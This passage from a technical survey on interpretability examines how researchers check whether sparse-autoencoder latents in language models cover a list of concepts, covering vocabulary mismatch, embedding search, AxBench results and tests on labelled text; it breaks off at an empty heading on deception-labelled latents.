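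$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_g \Pr\big[\,J(t^+, e_f) > J(t^-, e_f)\,\big]$$

An explanation that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. For instance, if one latent fires on "Tom" after "Hello" and the other on "Tom" after "Dear", "the name Tom" fits both, but "Tom after Hello" fits only the first. McCann proposes the score but does not test it with a language-model judge.

An alternative that takes less compute is to divide each detection score by the number of latents that share the explanation. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. The penalty makes little sense for coverage, because a second accurate plural-noun latent does not make the first one worse.

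### What shared explanations mean for a count

In a yes-or-no count, a concept counts once if the dictionary has at least one latent for it. If all 101 latents with the shared annotation do stand for plural nouns, that count is correct. The annotation becomes a problem when the researcher has to choose which latent to study or monitor.

The count is wrong only if the annotation is also too broad for every latent that has it. Some of the experts' notes suggest this happens. They describe particular plural-noun latents as active in algebra or scientific contexts, but the short annotation leaves that out. Under the strict rule, a latent for plural nouns in algebra does not represent plural nouns in general, so a dictionary with only such latents would produce a false match.

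The 82.1% figure also overstates how often a search of one dictionary would find duplicates. The sample combines latents from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M, and the 101 plural-noun latents come from 18 different places in the two models. A search limited to one layer would return fewer of them, but it could still return several, since they average between five and six per place, and ten latents in a single place share the annotation "she".

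The sample also contains many closely related grammatical concepts, such as plural nouns, plural subjects and singular verbs. Latents for animals or chemical elements might share explanations less often. McCann expects automatic explanations to collide at least as much as human ones, but has not measured this. The human annotations average only three words, so longer automatic explanations would probably be identical less often, but the differences in wording might not distinguish the latents any better.

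### Reducing false matches

Harder negatives address overbroad explanations most directly. If the explanation is "the name Tom", the judge should read texts that contain "Tom" but don't activate the latent. Researchers could also choose texts that activate a latent with a similar direction but not the latent itself. This works well if the dictionary has other latents for Tom, but may not help if it has only one. If the corpus has no suitable texts, a language model can write some, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests.

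The discrimination score, which compares similar latents, can show that "the name Tom" is too broad only if another latent also fires on Tom. It also cannot compare a latent with a broader one that fires on all the same texts, because no text activates only the narrower latent. This could happen if the dictionary has one latent for Tom in general and another for "Hello Tom". Harder negatives work in that case, so the two methods are best used together.

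Both methods take less compute if they are run after the search rather than before it. McCann suggests eight rivals and four pairs of texts for each rival, so the judge would read 64 texts per latent. Before the search, that would be 64 million texts for a dictionary of a million latents. After it, the total would be fewer than 93,000 if the search matched one latent to each of the 1,448 concepts in THINGSplus.

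Researchers can also discard latents with low-scoring explanations before searching. The Building Auditable project did this when it used latents to detect AI-generated text. It had a language model rewrite documents to remove whatever an explanation described, and compared the effect on the detector with the latent's estimated importance. For one version of the detector, keeping only explanations that scored above 0.7 raised the correlation between the two from 0.54 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.69 to 0.80 on another, which is reasonable evidence that the remaining explanations were more accurate.

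A detector can lose many latents and still work if the remaining ones carry similar information, but a coverage count misses every concept whose only latent is discarded. Suppose a search finds 60 correct matches and 20 false ones, and the researcher removes the 30% of latents with the lowest scores. If the scores do not distinguish correct matches from false ones, 42 correct and 14 false matches remain. A quarter of the matches are still false, and the count has up to 18 more misses.

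Explanation scores may do little to identify overbroad explanations. Puri and colleagues tested a score-based filter on neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only the 10% whose explanations best predicted activations token by token. Clarity and Responsiveness improved only slightly, and Purity got worse. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for SAE latents can also change greatly with the choice of test texts.

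The scores stored on Neuronpedia need particular caution. Some come from a test called fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that silent examples for GPT-2 latents had 3.6 marks on average and activating examples had 1.9. A simple rule that was given the number of marks in the silent examples, but not the explanation, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

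This result means that a stored score of 0.84 is weak evidence on its own that an explanation is accurate. It doesn't show that the judges relied on the number of marks, since removing the clue left the score of one of them, a Llama model, about the same. Chen also did not find that published rankings were wrong. Partly random dictionaries can also score highly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

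It is therefore safer to search all the explanations and use low scores to decide which matches to check first. Under the strict rule, vague explanations such as "important words" would not match any specific concept, so discarding them would do little harm. But their latents may still represent concepts on the list, so the researcher should have a better explainer describe these latents again before recording those concepts as absent.

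## Misses when the explanation and the list use different words

The search can miss a latent that stands for a listed concept, even when the latent's explanation is accurate, if the explanation and the list use different words. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, call this problem vocabulary mismatch.

### Six kinds of mismatch

The table gives an invented example of each kind. In every row, the latent fires on the listed concept and little else, so the correct decision is a match.

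| Kind | Concept on the list | Explanation | Embedding search | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | sofa | "couches and settees" | finds it | accepts it |
| Technical name | heart attack | "myocardial infarction" | usually finds it | accepts it |
| Class instead of member | oboe | "woodwind instruments" | often finds it | accepts it only under a lenient rule |
| Member instead of class | household appliances | "toasters and kettles" | often finds it | accepts it if narrower explanations count |
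| Word form instead of meaning | court cases | "the abbreviation 'v.' between names" | probably misses it | probably accepts it |
| Preceding context | politicians | "titles such as Senator" | may find it | accepts it only under a lenient rule |

A word search for the listed name misses all six. The entries for the other two methods are estimates. A judge can accept only explanations that a search has shortlisted.

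An explainer that has to describe briefly what the examples share could easily write "woodwind instruments" for a latent that fires only on oboes. A latent for all woodwinds would get the same explanation, so no rule based on the explanation's text can accept one and reject the other. The appliance latent is an easier case because Anthropic's rule, which accepts subsets, would accept it, although the strict rule would not.

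The court-case explanation describes what the text looks like rather than what it means, as "belt" did for the latent about having experience. A judge familiar with how lawyers write case names would probably see the connection. The politicians latent fires on surnames, but its explanation describes the words before them. Explanations based on a latent's outputs can have the opposite problem and describe what comes next.

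### How rarely people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time. Simulations suggested that a system accepting only its designer's favourite word would fail 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations.

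Brennan's *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (1996) gives the range as 0.07 to 0.18. Its example is the command for removing a file, for which people might try "delete", "erase", "kill", "destroy" or "trash".

Despite these figures, a search of explanations may miss fewer than 80% of concepts. An explanation has ten or twenty tokens, so it has several chances to include the listed name, and a concept like helium has no common synonym. Names for abstract concepts vary more. An explainer could describe a latent for sycophancy with "flattery", "excessive agreement" or "telling people what they want to hear", but a list has only one name for the concept unless its author adds others.

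People also pick up words from one another. In experiments where computer users typed questions, Brennan found that they switched to the system's term 37% of the time after it had used that term in an answer, and 94% of the time after it had questioned the term they had used. A researcher who browses a dictionary's explanations before writing the concept list will probably start using the explainer's words too. That would hide some misses, much as taking the list from the explanations does.

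### Where embedding search falls short

Embedding search handles synonyms much better than word search, though far from perfectly. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) built a test from short texts about what people like and queries such as "who likes apples?". In a version with 46 texts, they replaced the liked items with synonyms, for example "glasses" with "spectacles". The score of BM25, a standard form of word search, fell by more than 89%, while that of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

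With the original words, however, BM25 did far better than the embedding models. The best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the relevant texts in its top two results, even with only 46 texts to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all the texts and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly.

The test is harder than a search of explanations because a single vector has to represent a text that lists many unrelated things, while most explanations describe one thing. The length of the vectors doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Weller and colleagues optimised vectors directly on the correct answers and extrapolated the results. They estimated that 3,072 numbers would be enough to return any chosen pair from about 107 million texts, far more than the number of explanations in any dictionary discussed here. Real embedding models perform much worse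 than these optimised vectors, and training one on similar examples barely helped.

*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) is closer to concept matching. Its test has 404 short queries, such as "fried chicken", and 3,024 image captions, with a relevance label for every pair. BM25 scored 66.5, the embedding models scored 76 to 87, and people scored 98 on a ranking measure where 100 is perfect.

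In a comparison between BM25 and one small embedding model, BM25 did better on 40% of queries that name a single person, place, object or concept, and the embedding model did better on 28%. For queries with complex conditions, the embedding model did better on 73% and BM25 on 7%. Most entries on a concept list are single names, so a researcher should also run a word search, even if an embedding search does better overall.

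Some of the embedding models' misses match rows of the table. The models had trouble connecting class names to members of the class, such as "seafood" to particular kinds of seafood or "Cantonese-style roasted meats" to char siu. They also missed captions that contained the exact query. Further training on summaries and keywords raised the small model's score from 79 to as much as 92, but lowered its scores on product and video searches. A model trained specifically for explanations might therefore help, but it would need testing on concepts unlike its training examples.

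Embedding search is also weak on rare names. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a review of search methods, embedding models often capture the type of thing being searched for, such as a location, but fail to distinguish the right one from similar ones. A search for the London borough of Havering might therefore rank explanations about other boroughs above the correct one. A word search would find the correct explanation if it contained "Havering".

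Lowering the similarity threshold recovers some misses but also matches words with related meanings. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that opposites such as "hot" and "cold", and members of the same class such as "cat" and "dog", can score as high as true synonyms. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) points out, so it can't show which term is the class and which is the member. The similarity between "oboe" and "woodwind instruments" is the same whichever one is on the list.

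Explanations that name a class several levels above the concept are even harder to match. In tests on WordNet, a database that links English nouns to broader terms, *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) found that embedding search got worse as the number of steps between terms grew. "Armchair" is one step from "chair" but further from "furniture". Training on more distant pairs improved those results but worsened results for close pairs. The tests used vectors of only five numbers, so these problems may be smaller in larger models. If an explainer describes an armchair latent as "household objects", a search for "armchair" will probably miss it.

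### Patterns that none of the explanations mention

*DECODE* measures a worse problem than different wording, in which the explainer leaves out something that the activating examples clearly share. The study covers all 16,384 latents of one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Each latent has three explanations, from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each explanation has detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The embedding score measures whether the explanation is more similar to texts that activate the latent than to texts that don't.

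Two of the study's categories concern omissions. In Missed Syntax, the explanations leave out a shared surface pattern, such as a common word ending. In Missed Context, they leave out a shared topic, field or tone. Three experts sorted the latents independently, with these results:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
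| Missed Syntax | 70 (0.4%) | 1,187 (7.2%) | 820 (5.0%) |
| Missed Context | 731 (4.5%) | 243 (1.5%) | 590 (3.6%) |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Arbitrary split of one concept | 57 (0.3%) | 18 (0.1%) | 42 (0.3%) |

The two kinds of omission together make up 5% to 9% of the dictionary. Latents with no coherent pattern don't affect coverage, since they could not stand for a concept anyway. Among latents that are either well explained or have an omission, the share with an omission is 9% to 16%.

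These figures are rough. Each expert assigned only about 90 to 110 latents to a final category by hand, and a classifier extended those decisions to the rest. Only five to nine of each expert's hand-categorized latents had an omission. One of the researchers later labelled 233 latents more carefully, with help from a language model. Measured against those labels, the experts' decisions had an average F1 across categories of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. The experts also disagreed much more about which kind of omission was common than about how common omissions were overall.

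Missed Context is probably the more damaging kind for most concept lists, because they contain topics and objects rather than word endings. If a latent fires on plural nouns in algebra but all three explanations mention only plural nouns, a search for "algebra" misses it.

Rewording the query cannot fix this, because in an embedding search the score $s(q, e_i)$ depends on latent $i$ only through its explanation $e_i$. Two latents with the same explanation therefore get the same score for every query. If the algebra latent and a general plural-noun latent share an explanation, no synonym for "algebra" will return one without the other. A low enough threshold would return both, along with thousands of others, but the researcher would have no reason to pick the right one. The information that distinguishes them is still in the excerpts, so someone has to reread those.

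The scores sometimes indicate which latents to check. *DECODE* suggests that a high detection score with a low fuzzing score is a sign that the explainer identified the general context but missed a pattern in the marked tokens. However, the experts made little use of the scores.

People reading the excerpts can also miss a concept. One expert read the summary "missing" for a latent, found few cases of that idea in the excerpts and rejected the explanation. After looking more closely, the expert saw that the excerpts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision.

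### Adding synonyms to the query

The traditional remedy is query expansion, which means searching for several names at once. Furnas and colleagues recommended accepting an unlimited number of alternative names. They report, in a passage Durusau quotes on a blog, that rich lists of alternatives can raise success rates by a factor of three to five.

Suppose a list has five concepts: violin, heart attack, sofa, cougar and thunder. The dictionary has latents for the first three but not for the last two. It also has a latent for the sportswear brand Puma. The researcher searches the explanations for the words on the list, then searches again using synonyms.

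| Concept | Added synonyms | Explanation in the dictionary | Original search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violin | fiddle | "mentions of violins" | correct match | correct match |
| heart attack | myocardial infarction | "myocardial infarction" | miss | correct match |
| sofa | couch, settee | "couches and settees" | miss | correct match |
| cougar | puma, mountain lion | "the sportswear brand Puma" | correctly unmatched | false match |
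| thunder | thunderclap | none | correctly unmatched | correctly unmatched |

The original search finds one of the five concepts, or 20% coverage, and the wider search finds four, or 80%. The dictionary actually contains three, so the true coverage is 60%. The wider search is closer and finds all three, but one of its four matches is wrong.

Synonyms also bring in their other meanings, as "puma" does here. Brennan reports this trade-off from the 1987 experiments. With 20 synonyms for a command, the chance that two people would choose the same term rose to about 80%. But in a system with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command 15% of the time.

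The effect on an embedding search can also be large. In the earlier example, a concept had a 15% chance of at least one accidental pass in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Five independent queries per concept would raise this to 56%. Queries using real synonyms are not independent, so the increase would be smaller.

A judge can remove many of the new errors, such as matching the explanation "the sportswear brand Puma" to the concept of a cougar. Five names for each concept in THINGSplus, with ten candidates per name in each of 26 layers, would give the judge about 1.9 million pairs before removing duplicates. At a hundredth of a cent per pair, that costs $188, compared with $38 for one name per concept. The synonyms should come from a thesaurus or a fixed prompt used for the whole list. They should not come from a user who has already seen the scores, as they do in ConceptViz by Li and colleagues.

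### Several explanations for each latent

Researchers can also add words to the explanations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that gives each latent a set of descriptions instead of one, mainly to describe units that respond to several different things. When measuring coverage, the extra descriptions can prevent misses and also reveal false matches. For example, a latent with one description about oboes and another about tax forms does not stand for either concept.

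A researcher could also store several descriptions of the same pattern, as *DECODE* does with its three explainers. Its software splits the explanations into phrases and groups those with similar meanings. The researcher could then search all the phrases but give less weight to those from only one explainer.

Writing three explanations costs about three times as much as writing one, or roughly $600 per million latents at the earlier estimate of $200. It also gives unrelated concepts more chances to match, raising the 15% in the earlier example to 39% if the accidental matches are independent. The extra explanations can't recover the omissions in *DECODE*, because the experts looked at all three explanations before assigning those categories.

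A variant that takes less compute is to ask the explainer for one sentence plus a few keywords, including broader terms. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* uses a similar prompt to produce training data for its embedding model. Keywords would help most with synonyms and technical names. The broader terms would need a separate field, because otherwise every oboe latent would become a candidate for "musical instruments".

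### Semantic regexes

A stricter approach is to limit how the explainer can write. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small formal language for explanations, loosely modelled on regular expressions. It has three basic elements:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` matches forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
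- `[:field color:]` matches things in the category, such as "red" and "blue".

The explainer can combine these elements and restrict them to a context, such as politics. A coverage search for the concept of colour could then accept the field and reject the symbol. The explanation "references to color" does not distinguish between them.

Boggust and colleagues measured consistency by generating five explanations for each of a sample of GPT-2 latents, using different excerpts each time. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for two methods that produce ordinary English. They also describe two latents that both fire on "Advertisement". The latents' English explanations were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but their semantic regexes were the same.

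The 0.0% also matters for ordinary searches. With that method, the words in a stored explanation depend partly on which excerpts the explainer read, so a search can miss a concept in one run and match it in the next.

The accuracy results are more mixed. The first number in each cell is for semantic regexes, and the second is for the better of the two English methods.

| Dictionary | Clarity | Detection | Purity |
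|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, about 25,000 latents per layer | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.66 / 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, about 65,000 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.75 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English explanations. That is a fair conclusion for Clarity, and semantic regexes beat the weaker English method on Clarity and, slightly, on detection. But they score clearly lower on Purity than either English method, which is a drawback when the aim is to find latents that fire on one concept and little else.

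Explaining every latent in the GPT-2 dictionaries in this format with GPT-4o mini would cost about $65, compared with $54 and $68 for the English methods. The larger cost is replacing existing explanations, since public dictionaries mostly have English ones.

Semantic regexes also leave much of the vocabulary problem unsolved, because the explainer still chooses the word inside the brackets. A list with "car" can miss `[:field automobile:]`. Short explanations can also mislead. One latent that fires on the names of famous musicians got `[:field musician:]`, which wrongly suggests that it would fire on "guitarist".

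### Letting the explainer choose from the list

The most direct way to make the explanation and the list use the same words is to show the explainer the concept list along with the excerpts and ask which entry, if any, the latent stands for. Brennan similarly advises that spoken computer systems use only words they can also interpret as input.

Because the explainer reads the excerpts again, this method can recover patterns that the original explanation left out. An explainer given the word "algebra" may detect that all the plural nouns come from algebra. It may also identify the oboe latent, since the excerpts would mention no other woodwind.

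The method costs more because every prompt has to include the list. If each of the 1,448 names in THINGSplus takes three tokens, the list adds about 4,300 tokens per latent. At the GPT-4o mini price that Boggust and colleagues used, those tokens would cost about $1,100 for the 1.7 million latents in SAE Semantic Explorer, compared with less than $300 for writing ordinary explanations. Changing the concept list also means paying to run the prompts again, whereas ordinary explanations can be reused with any list.

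Having the explainer choose from the list also makes false matches more likely. An explainer that has to choose an entry will choose the nearest one, so the Fox News latent could be labeled "fox". As with a judge, the prompt must allow "none of these" and define ambiguous names. Even then, the list may lead the explainer to report concepts it would not have named on its own. Keeping the original explanation beside the chosen entry lets a researcher find the latents where the two disagree and check their excerpts.

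## Testing matched latents on text

An explanation can name a concept that the latent doesn't respond to, so a researcher has to run labelled texts through the model to check. Searching explanations greatly reduces this work because only the matched latents need testing, although the search was meant to avoid it altogether.

### Building a test

The researcher first collects or generates texts that express the concept. Some should do so without using its name, since otherwise a latent that responds only to the name would pass the test. The test also needs texts without the concept, including some hard negatives, which use the concept's words without expressing the concept.

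A text's score is usually the latent's highest activation on any token in the text. This table gives invented scores for a latent matched to "fox", meaning the animal.

| Text | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "A fox crossed the lawn at dusk" | positive | 6 |
| "The fox got into the henhouse" | positive | 5 |
| "They followed the fox for miles" | positive | 4 |
| "The vixen moved her cubs to a new den" | positive | 0 |
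| Four texts on unrelated subjects | ordinary negatives | 0 each |
| "Fox News called the election early" | hard negative | 7 |
| "She gave an interview to Fox" | hard negative | 5.5 |
| "Fox cancelled the series" | hard negative | 4.5 |
| "He tried to outfox his rivals" | hard negative | 0 |

Against the ordinary negatives, the positive texts score higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and tie in the other four. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so here it is 0.875. Against the hard negatives, the positive texts score higher in only six pairs and tie in one, so the AUROC is 0.41, which is worse than guessing. A researcher who used only ordinary negatives would probably accept this latent, although it responds to the word "fox" in any sense and misses the vixen. FADE's Clarity and Responsiveness are rescaled versions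 of the same measure.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so it can make a latent look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on 90% of positive texts and 5% of negative ones. Its AUROC is 0.925. But if only one text in 100 contains the concept, about 85% of the texts the latent fires on will lack the concept. For a rare concept, the researcher should also report precision.

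The texts should also cover the languages and styles in which the researcher plans to use the latent, since an English-only test can miss failures in other languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests labels on Serbian, which is written in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. Labels that worked in well-represented languages had miss rates in Serbian up to four times the within-language baseline. Miss rates also differed by a factor of up to 1.35 between the two alphabets, although the texts were otherwise identical.

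### An early test on neurons

Researchers tested explanations this way before SAEs became common. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined the explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Roughly 1,700 of these, the top 0.6%, had an explanation score of at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of them.

For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each one in a sentence. Huang and colleagues also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fitted the explanation. The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the examples that made them fire fitted the explanations. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons.

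Some errors would be hard to guess from the explanations. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One explained as reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". The original explanation scores did not help identify the bad explanations either, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1, although all 300 scores were already high, which limits how strong the correlation could be.

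Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons with similar explanations by training a small classifier to combine their activations. Sixteen such neurons reached an F1 of 0.73, but sixteen random neurons reached 0.69. A trained combination can therefore do well even when the explanations contribute little, so anyone who uses a group of latents to represent a concept should run the same test on a random group.

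These results are for neurons, which usually respond to several unrelated things, so they probably overstate the problem for SAE latents.

### AxBench's two selection rules

The main measurement for latents comes from *AXBENCH*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They used dictionaries for two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they took the Neuronpedia explanations of 500 latents and treated each one as a concept.

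Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts by answering ordinary instructions while working the concept into the answer, with instructions to avoid copying the concept's wording if possible. The negative texts are the Gemma model's own answers to other instructions. Each concept also has about 72 test texts, which include hard negatives. For the hard negatives, GPT-4o mini listed words related to the concept, looked for a second, unrelated meaning of each word, and wrote an answer using that meaning. For the concept "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", a hard negative could be about the roots of a tree.

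Wu and colleagues chose a latent for each concept in two ways. The first was to take the latent that the explanation was written for. The second was to ignore explanations, calculate every latent's AUROC on the training texts, and keep the latent with the highest. They then tested how well both latents separated the test texts.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average AUROC |
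|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent with the concept as its explanation | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen on labelled text | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Language model that reads the text | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| Direction calculated from labelled text | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |

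The last method subtracts the average activations on negative texts from the average on positive texts, then measures how far each new text's activations lie along the resulting direction. The language model's score of 0.929 suggests that a target of 1.0 is unrealistic, since some of the texts or concepts are probably ambiguous. The latents with matching explanations still score far below 0.929.

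To get an idea of the size of the gap, consider a latent that never fires on negative texts and fires on a share $t$ of positive ones. Its AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + t}{2}$$

A score of 0.695 corresponds to firing on 39% of the positive texts, and a score of 0.917 to firing on 83%. An average of 0.695 could also come from a mix of very good latents and useless ones.

### What explains the gap

The concept and the explanation are the same text, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap. A search for the concept would return the right explanation first, and any judge would accept it. The most obvious other cause of the low score is that many explanations are inaccurate, like the web-development label in *SAEExplainer* for a latent that responds to Dart.

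Another possibility is that the explanation is reasonable but a different latent detects the concept better. That latent's explanation may use different words or describe something broader. A coverage count would still be right to include the concept, but the search would give the researcher the wrong latent.

Latents with no coherent pattern, which made up 43% to 46% of the dictionary in *DECODE*, probably contribute a lot to the gap. No explanation of such a latent could be accurate, but the explainer writes one anyway, and AxBench may have sampled it as a concept. If 45% of AxBench's labelled latents scored 0.5, the others would need to average only about 0.85 to produce the overall 0.695. This is speculative because the 45% comes from *DECODE*, which covers a different dictionary.

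Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results at least partly to the explanations, most of which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. They say Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Better explainers would probably narrow the gap.

It is also uncertain how well the 0.695 applies to an ordinary concept list. AxBench includes concepts that few people would search for, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". Explanations that match a clear name like "helium" may well be more accurate on average. But a real search also has to handle differences in wording, which AxBench removes.

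### Why the higher score needs care

Labelled text helped choose the latents behind the 0.917 average, so we shouldn't expect a search of explanations alone to reach it. Testing on new texts removes most of the advantage of picking, from thousands of latents, ones that scored well by chance. But the same process generated the training and test texts, so a latent may respond only to differences in style among them.

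The classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, almost the same as the selected latents, which shows how easy the texts are to separate. Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. One possible source of bias is that GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a latent that responded to GPT-4o mini's style would do well in the selection. GPT-4o mini also wrote the hard negatives, which should lower that latent's score. But if half of the negative test texts were hard and the other half were Gemma's, a latent that detected only the style would still score 0.75.

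The hard negatives also test for only one kind of error. They can reveal a "fox" latent that responds to Fox News, but not a "London" latent that responds to every European capital, because GPT-4o mini had instructions to reject any second meaning that overlapped with the concept. The prompt also allowed GPT-4o mini to return no related words for very broad or technical concepts, so vague explanations, which are especially likely to cause false matches, may have had fewer hard negatives or none.

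Papers from 2026 describe the two rules more explicitly. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports the results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and labels the 0.755 "paired feature, no selection" and the 0.911 "labels at selection". The abstract, however, counts both the second rule and Rumbelow's own method as unsupervised. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, also choose latents by how well their activations fit labelled examples. They list SAEs as a method without labels and note that the examples are used only to select latents after training. This accurately describes how the dictionary was trained, but a reader could easily take 0.911 as the result of a method that needs no labelled text.

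Rumbelow's results also show that a method can score highly after selection without having a separate unit for each concept. The method divides activations into regions, each built around an activation that actually occurred, and scores a text by how close its tokens come to a region. Under AxBench's second rule, the best version scored 0.937 using 5,796 regions. A version with only 226 regions still scored 0.889 on the 500 concepts. Because there were fewer regions than concepts, at least one region must have been used for three or more concepts, so it cannot have stood for each of them in the strict sense. Sparse latents may behave differently, but the same could happen if one broad latent separates the texts for several related concepts.

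Despite these problems, the second rule is a useful addition to a search. Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 examples for one concept at about $0.008, so examples for 1,500 concepts would cost about $12. A researcher could apply the rule to every concept that has no match or whose matched latent fails the test. The researcher would still need people to check a sample of the texts, and would have to test the selected latent on harder negatives than AxBench's.

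Detection is the relevant test for a coverage count, but a latent that detects a concept well may be a poor choice for making the model write about it. In AxBench's steering test, which scores outputs from 0 to 2, the latents chosen on labelled text averaged 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 of the latents with matching explanations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes the weak steering results partly to how Wu and colleagues chose latents. After removing latents with little effect on the output, it found that SAEs did better in one layer of Gemma 2 9B than the other methods that change activations, and reached 91% of the best method's score in another layer.

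### Latents that miss their own concept

When a latent doesn't activate on texts written for its concept, the explanation may be wrong, or the latent may respond only to some examples of a correctly described concept. The test by Tian and colleagues separates these possibilities because it doesn't use the explanation. GPT-4.1 mini is given only 15 excerpts that activate the latent and writes ten new texts like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

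In early experiments, adding the automatic explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think this was because some explanations were too general and imprecise. This fits the other evidence of overbroad explanations and is a good reason to use excerpts when testing the latent itself.

If a latent fires on texts that resemble its own excerpts but not on texts written for the listed concept, its explanation is probably inaccurate or broader than the latent. If it fires on neither, a better explanation won't help. Of the latents with good interpretability scores mentioned earlier, 6% fired on at most half of the new texts. Low sensitivity is uncommon in such latents, but a search can't detect it because the explanation and the excerpts both look right.

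Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs. A larger dictionary may therefore cover more concepts while the average latent misses more examples of its concept. A yes-or-no count of covered concepts would show only the gain in coverage.

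These figures also suggest that low sensitivity is not the main reason for AxBench's AUROC of 0.695, since a latent that fired on 90% of positive texts and no negative ones would score 0.95. The comparison is rough, because Tian and colleagues tested only latents that fired often enough and still fired on shortened excerpts. These criteria excluded 51% of latents in the dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% in those of a million, including many of the rare latents that a long concept list is meant to find.

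### Checking a few latents by hand

A researcher with only a few matches can test them interactively. ConceptViz, the search tool that ranks dictionaries for a concept, shows how a latent responds to any text the user enters. It also plots sample texts by how strongly they activate the latent and how similar they are to its explanation. A text with high activation and low similarity may reveal something the explanation leaves out.

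Li and colleagues describe a case in which a user searched for "plant" and chose a latent in layer 4 with the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tokens it responded to included "plants" and "planted", which seemed to confirm the match. But one text with high activation and low similarity used "plant" to mean a factory. The user then entered new texts containing the word and concluded that the latent mainly responds to the token "plant", although it also has botanical associations.

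When the user turned the latent up, the model wrote more about plants and botany, given a prompt about a garden. On its own, this result would have supported the original match. But that prompt already favours the botanical meaning of "plant", so it could not have revealed the confusion with factories. Under the strict rule, the match is false if the latent fires as readily on factories as on vegetation, and one text is not enough to determine whether it does.

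The other case shows why the user needs to define the concept before testing. A search for "superhero" led to a latent in layer 11, explained as "references to superhero characters and their narratives", that fired strongly on superhero names. The user then looked for other latents that fired on names such as Superman and Batman, and examined one with a similar explanation. This second latent also fired on film franchises like Harry Potter, but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend.

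The user concluded that the first latent represents heroes in general and the second represents characters from entertainment franchises. The first conclusion holds only if the first latent fires on figures like Hercules. If it does, it may be too broad for "superhero", since many people would not call Hercules one. By their definition, the second latent would be correct in not firing on Hercules, but its firing on Harry Potter would be an error. If the listed concept were "hero", a text about Hercules would be a positive example, and the second latent would fail by not firing on it. As with ambiguous names, the researcher should settle the definition before seeing the activations.

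### Latents labelled for deception

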